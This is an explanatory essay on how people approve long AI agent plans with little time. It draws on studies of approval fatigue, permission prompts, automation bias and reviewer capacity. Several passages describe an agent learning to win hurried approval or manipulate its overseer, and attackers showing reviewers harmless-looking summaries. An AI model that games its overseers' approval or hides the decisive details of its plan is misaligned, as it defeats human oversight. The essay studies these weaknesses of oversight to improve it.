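# Approving complex AI plans with limited human attention and time

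## Why is approving an AI's plan in a few minutes a problem?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human direction between them. It searches files, runs commands, sends messages and moves data. Many agents first write a plan that lists the steps they propose to take and the reasons for them. A person reads the plan and approves it, rejects it, or approves it with changes. The person or body the agent acts for, and whose approval it seeks, is called the principal, a term from law and economics.

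An AI can now write a plan much faster than a person can read it. Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. An AI agent has produced a plan of 1,000 steps and 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, and the hospital's director has twenty minutes to approve or reject it. If she approves it, the agent starts work on every patient's records. If she rejects it, the hospital stays on a system it has already decided to leave, and the next plan will probably be no shorter. The twenty minutes are her attention budget, the amount of focused attention she can give to one decision.

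### What an approval covers

A real agent may answer to several principals at once. The AI company Anthropic lists three for its model Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ranks instructions from itself, developers and users in a Chain of Command. OpenAI also expects its models to fill in details that their instructions leave out, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The hospital's plan consists almost entirely of such details, because the director asked only for a migration and specified none of the plan's 1,000 steps.

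Approval can come before the work or during it. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, people used an agent for everyday jobs such as planning a trip or making a currency transaction. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and the user edited it. The user then approved or changed each action as the agent carried out the plan.

Approving an AI's actions one at a time has already begun to wear people out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both told the US government that a core weakness of this method is approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer. The same document also lists the alternative of reviewing the plan before the agent runs it, which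 replaces a thousand small approvals with one very long review. Most agents do not yet work at that scale. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, whereas the hospital's plan is at least a hundred times as long.

An approved plan is also only a forecast of what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced software developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour, and counts this among the shortcuts people take when oversight is too demanding. A director who read the whole 100,000-word plan would still have to trust the agent to follow it.

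### Asking first, and intent alignment

The researcher Paul Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that by alignment he means intent alignment, the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. He gives the example of an agent that goes out to buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. Christiano still calls the agent aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wanted.

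An agent can therefore be intent-aligned and still give the hospital director a plan that would lose patients' allergy records, because it misread an instruction or missed a side effect. Christiano would also expect such an agent to try to find out what she wants. It should weigh how much the decision matters to her and how sure it is of its guess against the annoyance of one more question.

A more ambitious aim is value learning, which means building AI that learns what people value and acts on that. Such an agent would need its model of the director's values to be right about privacy, cost, the patience of the nursing staff and the risk to patients, including in combinations that nobody has yet thought about. An agent that shows her the plan first can work with a much rougher idea of what she wants, because it only has to produce a plan worth showing her. She supplies the remaining judgment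 when she approves or rejects it.

Christiano described a version of this in 2014, which he called the approval-directed agent. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead chooses whatever best serves the goal it was given, so if that goal is slightly wrong, the agent has a reason to hide the error and carry on. Christiano argues that approval-directed agents should fail more gently. If a listless Hugh rated everything superficially, the result would be a lazy assistant rather than a hostile one, and somebody would soon notice. A hospital that moves its records only once has less chance to notice and adjust. The design's limitation is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so an approval-directed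 chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

Christiano's rule relies on the rating an overseer would give an action if he had "considered it at length". The director's answer after twenty minutes with a 1,000-step plan may differ a good deal from the one she would give after a week, and an agent that learned to win her hurried approval would be pursuing the wrong goal. Christiano saw a form of this danger. He noted that Hugh, the overseer in his example, might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that an agent that maximised Hugh's ratings might find exactly those actions. One reader objected that a search for the best-rated course would turn up a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving. Another answered that this follows only if Arthur, the agent, searches over whole sequences and Hugh rates each as a unit. Someone who approves a complete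 plan is also rating a whole sequence as a unit.

The alignment researcher Seth Herd has applied similar thinking to AI built on language models. In *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023), he proposed that the main goal of a highly capable general AI should be to do what its principal means. (DWIM stands for "do what I mean"; corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's openness to correction.) He later extended the phrase to "do what I mean and check". The AI uses its knowledge of language to infer what an instruction means, and checks with the person when the likely consequences pass a threshold the person has set or when it has conflicting readings of the instruction. Herd compares it to a good employee who, when told to set up a European division, brings the boss the possible plans before committing any money, because each would close off different opportunities. He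 thinks it clumsy to infer a person's values from behaviour when one could ask, and he doubts that people know what they want well enough for an AI to work it out for them.

In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (2024), Herd grants that an AI with good values of its own would be better, almost by definition, than one that follows instructions. He argues for this humbler target because approximate understanding is enough when the AI can be told it has misunderstood. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he thought developers were more likely to choose this target, and that it was harder to reach, than he had first believed. Checking would prevent many over-literal readings of an order, he wrote, but it would not be foolproof, and it makes safety depend on people, whom he calls notoriously unreliable. In reply to the post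 *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, he explained that he means the fairly modest goal of following instructions as the person intended them, in the short term.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, had objected earlier that Christiano's narrow definition draws attention away from urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs. The objection applies to approving plans, because a persuasive plan can sway the judgement of the person assessing it.

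I think the practical difficulty is simpler than any of these disputes, a view I take from a passing remark by Herd.

An AI can easily summarise its plan and ask for approval, but the director can judge the plan well in a few minutes only if the summary includes whatever would have changed her mind. Christiano has described a person whose AI defends a design for a particle accelerator with an argument the person cannot understand. Approving such a plan is a gamble, but if the director refused every plan she did not understand, she would give up a large share of what the AI could do.

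### Length, speed and number

Three different mismatches can leave a principal in the director's position, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The length mismatch arises when a plan is too long to read in the time available. The director's plan has 1,000 steps and 100,000 words, which would take six hours and forty minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a common round figure for adult reading. In twenty minutes she can read 5,000 words, or about fifty steps, which is 5% of the plan and leaves her no time to think. If she keeps half the time for thinking, she can read about twenty-five steps. To cover all 1,000 in twenty minutes, she would have 1.2 seconds for each.

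Word counts can understate the problem, because a short line may authorise a great deal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a request to run a setup script as an example of an uninformative request. The command looks routine, but approval covers any code inside the script. A step in the hospital's plan that reads "run the conversion program" takes a second to read and may carry most of the risk.

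The speed mismatch arises when an answer is due before the principal can consider the question. The director might have a free afternoon and still face it if the only window for switching systems closes in twenty minutes. With a week's notice, she might face only the length mismatch, because wards and budgets fill the rest of her diary. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must process an agent's intermediate actions and outputs as they appear, faster than anyone could meaningfully review them. Rules on oversight offer little help. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, and governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues find that they contain little about whether a person could realistically do it at each decision.

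The number mismatch arises when too many plans arrive, even if each is short and none is urgent. If the director received ten plans a day like the hospital's, spending twenty minutes on each would take 200 minutes, and reading them all in full would take 4,000 minutes, more than eight working days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and says the volume of activity compounds with the number of agents. It can go unnoticed because reviewers may have stopped scrutinising requests long before a harmful one gets through.

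Some users stop reviewing actions altogether rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatically approved actions, in some cases because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything without asking.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing their agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. These reasons correspond closely to the speed, number and length of AI plans. The paper suggests that the practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep moving more than growing trust. A record of repeated approvals is therefore poor evidence that the person approving the plans was satisfied with them.

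Alignment researchers have studied a related problem called scalable oversight. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the term to 2016 work by Amodei and colleagues. One difficulty is that it is expensive to have people evaluate an AI system's behaviour frequently.

### The details that would change the answer

The director needs to know only the plan's decision-relevant details, which are the facts that would change the principal's answer if he or she knew them. Suppose step 640 deletes the old records, and step 702 checks whether the allergy entries arrived intact in the new system. If the director knew this, she would refuse, or order the deletion to wait until after the check. The order in which the departments move might take 10,000 words to describe without changing her answer.

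Whether a detail matters depends on who is approving the plan and what she already knows. A director with a complete copy of the records in an outside archive might accept the deletion. Details can also matter only in combination. Step 640 is ordinary tidying up and step 702 is an ordinary precaution, but they are in the wrong order, and sixty-two steps separate them. If the director spent her twenty minutes reading fifty steps picked at random, she would have a one in twenty chance of reading step 640 and about a one in 400 chance of reading both.

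The question is whether a summary, or splitting the reading among several people, can let the director decide as she would after reading everything. That decision might still be mistaken, since she could read all 100,000 words and approve a bad plan. The standard is demanding all the same, and people with limited information, time and computing power do not usually meet it. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality starts from this observation.

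Writing an adequate summary is hard because the writer has to judge which facts would change the director's answer before she has seen them. The writer will often be the same AI that wrote the plan. Outsiders may also try to influence the summary. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose work on traps for AI agents appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, expect attacks that put harmless-looking summaries in front of human reviewers, who tend to trust the output of automated systems.

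## How much can one person read, and how much do AI agents produce?

The round figure of 250 words a minute for adult reading is close to measured speeds. In *How Many Words Do We Read Per Minute?* (2019), Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of silent reading in English, with 18,573 participants in total. He estimated an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, and attributed the gap to the longer words in non-fiction. He found that most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. The average reader would need seven hours for the hospital's plan. Someone reading 300 words a minute would need about five and a half hours, more than sixteen times the director's attention budget.

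### Judging is slower than reading

Reading speed is an upper bound on how fast anyone can judge a text by reading it, because judging takes more than taking in the words. The director would also have to compare each step with the others, check it against what she knows of her wards, and perhaps call the pharmacy to verify a claim. Brysbaert's figures don't include the time for this work. She could skim faster than 238 words a minute, but only by skipping some of the words.

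Software engineers have some idea of how much slower judging is than reading, because some of them have recorded how long they spent inspecting code and which faults they caught. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed such records for two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). The developers followed the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their hours and mistakes and review their own work. Slower reviews caught a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. A rate of 200 lines an hour or less worked well, but at that rate the developers still found only somewhat more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

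If a line of code holds about ten words, 200 lines an hour is 2,000 words an hour, a seventh of the average reading speed. At that pace, the director would need fifty hours to get through the hospital's plan. In twenty minutes she would cover six or seven steps, compared with forty-eight at average reading speed. She could probably go faster than a code inspector, because English prose is easier to follow than code, but a plan full of database commands and file transfers would slow her down.

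Memory sets another limit. Nelson Cowan reviewed several decades of experiments in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and concluded that adults can keep only about four chunks in mind at once when they cannot rehearse or group them. A chunk is anything that memory treats as one unit, such as a familiar phrase. This limit matters most for faults that involve a combination of steps. To notice that the deletion at step 640 comes too early, the director must still remember it at step 702, about 6,000 words and twenty-five minutes of reading later. Notes or expertise would help her. A database administrator who has seen migrations fail may remember "never delete before checking" as a single chunk and look for violations from the first page.

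In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister propose a more general limit. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about ten bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English letters are so predictable from the letters before them that each carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar values for video games and memory contests.

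In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that such tasks capture the deliberate part of behaviour and miss the constant, fast control of muscles and posture that makes it possible. This objection matters less for a director deciding at her desk whether to sign a plan. But typing and video games measure people's output, and her only output is a yes or no. The estimate suggests that deliberate thought is slow without showing how many steps she can weigh in twenty minutes. The inspection records are more useful for that question.

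### What agents write in a week

Anthropic has reorganised much of its work around agents built on Claude. Anthropic's *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

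Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. In his commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer and blogger Lorin Hochstein goes through the study's estimate by department. The last column below converts his figures into the equivalent number of plans the length of the hospital's.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week | Equivalent in 100,000-word plans |
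|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 2 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 4 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 6 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 64 |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of a week would get through about 40% of one week's output.

The calculation starts from the average number of tokens (fragments of text) that agents write in a session, and assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. The estimate may overstate how much people need to read, since it covers everything the agents wrote, much of which may not matter to anyone. It may also understate the time needed, because 250 words a minute is a speed for reading prose. If all 6.4 million words were code, an inspector working at 200 ten-word lines an hour would need about 3,200 hours.

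People do not read everything agents produce, and the agents spend much of their time waiting for people to respond. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input made up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at the company. The percentage alone does not show how much of that time employees spent thinking hard about their answers, dealing with other agents, or away from work.

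The agents are also poor at showing which requests to answer first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an older argument by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues that an automated teammate needs some model of what the people around it are doing to know when to interrupt them.

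Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents, which the study calls meta-work. The share of interactive sessions devoted to it rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group. Some employees have built agents that sort other agents' requests, or have set one agent to review another's work. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to the company's growth. So a good part of any time the agents have saved has not gone into reading what they produce.

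All this comes from one company reporting on itself, and that company sells the agents it describes and was preparing to offer its shares to the public. The evidence is internal data and seventeen interviews, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic, one is a professor at MIT and one works for the software company Atlassian. They warn that more code is not necessarily better code and that most of the economy could not copy many of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic's staff probably use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so a typical office in 2026 would have far less to read. Hochstein also notes that the report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business, and an idle agent may cost very little.

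### What happens when the reviewers fall behind

Outside researchers have studied the same problem at a different firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

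The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, which at 200 lines an hour raises the inspection time from about ten minutes to about eighteen.

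The company kept up mainly by letting a larger share of pull requests skip human review. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of all pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. The capacity for careful review seems to have hardly grown, regardless of volume. This effect is separate from approval fatigue.

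He and colleagues did not find that the code got worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written requests, they left about 9% more comments than on other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Much of the lost reading may therefore have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues are more cautious, because reversals and quick fixes don't capture outages, defects that are slow to appear, or code that nobody will be able to maintain. The company may also have attached its "created by AI" label to the safer changes. It was an unusually favourable place for the experiment, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. A software company can also usually reverse a bad change the next morning, whereas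 the hospital cannot reverse step 640 once the old records are gone.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, relied much less on human reading. He used AI agents to complete a 535,496-line port of Bun in eleven days. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or sixty-seven working weeks, to inspect that many lines. Thirty-one inspectors working eight hours a day could have done it in eleven days, but on Kemerer and Paulk's figures they would still have missed a large share of the defects.

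Tests took the place of that reading. A software test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer, and a computer can run thousands of tests while an inspector reads one page. Tests suit a port well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. They are weaker where nobody has written down the right answer. They also catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and a port can pass them all and still contain a security hole or code that no human engineer understands.

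The hospital could use the same method by migrating a copy of the records and having a program compare every allergy entry in the new system with the old one. The director would learn more from this than from an hour of reading. But the comparison needs the old records as its reference, and the plan deletes them sixty-two steps before it uses them.

### How many agents one person can serve

Research on people who operate several robots at once offers a simple measure of the load. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich defined it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) and called it fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working. It depends on how long a robot can run unattended (N) and how long the person needs for each request (I):

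fan-out = N / I + 1

If a robot works alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of a person's time, one person can serve (N + I) / I robots, or N / I + 1. The same formula applies to AI agents. If each agent runs for 30 minutes on its own and each request takes 5 minutes to answer, one person can serve seven agents. If each request takes 20 minutes, the person can serve two and a half, so a third agent would spend part of its time waiting.

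Real operators can handle fewer agents than the formula predicts, because it assumes that requests arrive one after another, that the person has nothing else to do, and that switching between agents takes no time. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied how one operator controls several drones, therefore added to I the time a drone waits in a queue or waits for the operator to notice it. If each agent in the example loses another 5 minutes per request this way, fan-out drops from seven to four.

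Fan-out grows if agents run for longer or if people answer faster, but both create problems for an approver. An agent that runs for longer between requests usually needs approval for a longer plan, which takes more time to judge. For one person to serve seven agents while spending 400 minutes reading each plan as long as the hospital's, each agent would have to work unattended for 2,400 minutes, or forty hours, on every plan. Approvers can easily answer faster if they stop reading, as many of the reviewers in He and colleagues' company did.

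A related calculation shows what approval does to the speed of a single job. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to do a piece of work and a person takes 20 minutes to approve it, so the whole job lasts 80 minutes. A new model then does the work in 1 minute. The job now lasts 21 minutes, so it is 3.8 times faster although the AI is sixty times faster. An AI that took no time at all would make it only four times faster. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

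1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is 0.75, because the AI's part took 60 of the 80 minutes, and s is 60.

After the change, the person's 20 minutes make up 95% of the job's time. Doubling the AI's speed again would save 30 seconds, while halving the approval time would save 10 minutes. A manager who wants faster results therefore has much more reason to cut approval time than to buy a faster model. This incentive is even stronger when the approver is careful. If the director read the whole plan at the average speed, her part would take seven hours, and making the AI sixty times faster would shorten the job only from eight hours to seven hours and one minute.

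## What happens to judgement when approvals are many and hurried?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people catch a dangerous request among harmless ones. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, asked for permission by default before many of its actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it.

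Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered fifty or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, regardless of session length.

The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, where a human check would have been most useful.

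### How far to trust the result

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey in which 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have approved the command because they judged, correctly, that it could do no harm there. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The experimenters had good reason to hide what they were measuring, because testers who knew would have watched for dangerous commands.

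Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. If testers who clicked faster got through more prompts, some of the fall comes from differences in who reached the fiftieth prompt, rather than from the effect of reviewing fifty prompts.

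The company also had a product to justify, and it published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default for most subscribers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also pointed out that every participant had the same experience. The study therefore had no comparison group that answered fewer prompts or had something to lose.

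### What a 97% approval rate means

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex and look harder at the plans.

The 97% figure cannot establish this on its own. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Careful and careless reviewers would both have high approval rates when nearly every request is safe, so a planted harmful command is a much better test than a usage log.

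The gap between 3% and 39% also has several possible explanations. Plans may need changes more often, and a user who sends one back may only want a different database or one step fewer. A page of proposals contains more to disagree with than a single command. Plans also tend to arrive while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas many of the later commands carry out something the user has already agreed to. The 39% suggests that people engage with plans, which is encouraging for the hospital's director, but it doesn't show that they reject the bad ones or that they would engage as closely with 100,000 words.

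Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. These users may still be supervising in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, although The Decoder describes that increase as small.

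People describe themselves as more careful than the experiment found. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that they did not give risky requests this extra attention.

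### Why people approve what they should refuse

Approval fatigue can explain only a small part of the testers' failure. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session still approved it about 83% of the time, compared with about 95% after fifty or more prompts.

Some approval prompts leave out facts that people need to decide well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In one, a user had said that an auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file. The recipient and file name looked fine, but the agent had built the file from raw invoices several steps earlier. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation after only twelve decisions,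 and so is the rarity of unsafe requests, since they made up half the total.

Other volunteers saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps, and they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. A second group, whose interface also combined the relevant steps into one statement of the consequence, approved 24.2%, although the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. The second group took about 33 seconds over a typical decision, compared with 16 for volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt, and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, the hospital's 1,000 steps would take the director more than nine hours. Outside the laboratory, uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers.

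People also often miss things that are rarely present. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything stop looking sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replied in 2007 that people rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their previous answer, so many of the misses might be hasty button presses. Wolfe's group later found that the chance to correct did not remove the problem in more realistic searches, and a person who approves an irreversible command does not get that chance.

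An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) fits this pattern. Thirty-four people without software backgrounds approved or refused every action of an agent during a simulated day. Seven of the eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The rate may be higher because bad requests were common, but the day was also short and the descriptions were in plain language. Participants also distinguished between kinds of overreach. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post saying that the user was travelling only 21% of the time.

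Yan's participants were not stricter when they had fewer prompts. A second group set standing rules in advance, which cut the prompts from eighteen to about eleven. This group approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. This comparison is loose, because the rules determined which requests the second group saw.

People get worse at detecting signals during a long, monotonous watch, a decline called loss of vigilance. Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force and published the classic experiment in 1948. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate rose only slightly after that. Approving requests is less passive than watching a dial, but it is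 repetitive too, because the answer is nearly always the same.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence, including one's own knowledge, contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of 40 images. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced scored 82% and 46%, so expertise helped but did not fully protect them. The hospital's director, who is no expert in databases, may be similarly prone to accept a flawed plan from an AI agent.

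Time pressure reduces accuracy even when people have no machine advice. In a 2016 experiment by ALQahtani and colleagues, 42 senior medical residents each diagnosed eight written cases, and the experimenters kept telling half of them that they were behind schedule. The hurried residents spent 96 seconds on a case and had an average accuracy score of 0.33 out of 1, compared with 152 seconds and 0.51 for the others.

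Hurry also changes how people use AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance. The kinds that worked best under time pressure were not always the best without it. People who tended to accept the AI's wrong answers also used the help differently from others, so no single form of assistance suited everyone. Copying the AI saves time and often gives the right answer, which is one reason inattention can be rational.

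### Habit or earned trust

These experiments last minutes or hours, but people who work with agents approve their output for months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 programmers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of people's reviews. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

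Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers look less closely because earlier reviews went well. But the agents also received updates during the period, so reviewers may have correctly learned to trust the code more. Yu and colleagues reply that such reviewers would approve more often but inspect as thoroughly as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. That reply is weak, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on.

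Yu and colleagues' comparison of experience with dates is more persuasive. A person's approval rate followed the number of agent reviews they had done much more closely than it followed the date. If better agents explained the rise, approval would have followed the date more closely. But experience and date are hard to separate because each person's reviews also accumulate over time, and the study did not directly measure code quality. Rising approval may therefore combine some justified trust with some loss of care.

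### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Reviewers were signing off a computer's decisions in bulk before AI agents existed. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 ProPublica article by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes how this worked at Cigna, a health insurer. A computer system flagged claims where the diagnosis was not one the company accepted for the test or treatment, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The hospital's director would have equally little time for each step of her plan.

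Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. If the system was only matching codes against a list, a doctor's reading might have added little, but then the doctor's signature on each refusal gave patients no extra protection. The reporting did not establish how many refusals were mistaken. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors would seldom have learned of a mistake.

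The Cigna doctors refused requests, whereas most people who supervise agents approve them, but in both cases the hurried answer was the one the computer had already proposed. A hospital that rejected plans by default when reviews were hurried would avoid some bad plans but also throw out good ones unread.

### Attention as a limited supply

If each request uses up some attention, sending a reviewer more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a model. A program called a guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to a person, which Turan calls escalation. Turan assumes that the person is perfectly reliable at first and then tires:

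r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, n is the number of requests reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance drops to 60% at the 45th request and to its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never escalates them or because a tired reviewer approves them. As the guard escalates more actions, it misses fewer dangerous ones but the reviewer misses more, so the safest policy is to escalate some actions but not all. Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions of the kind that coding agents take, about two-thirds of which needed approval or blocking.

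| Reviewer's capacity (requests) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

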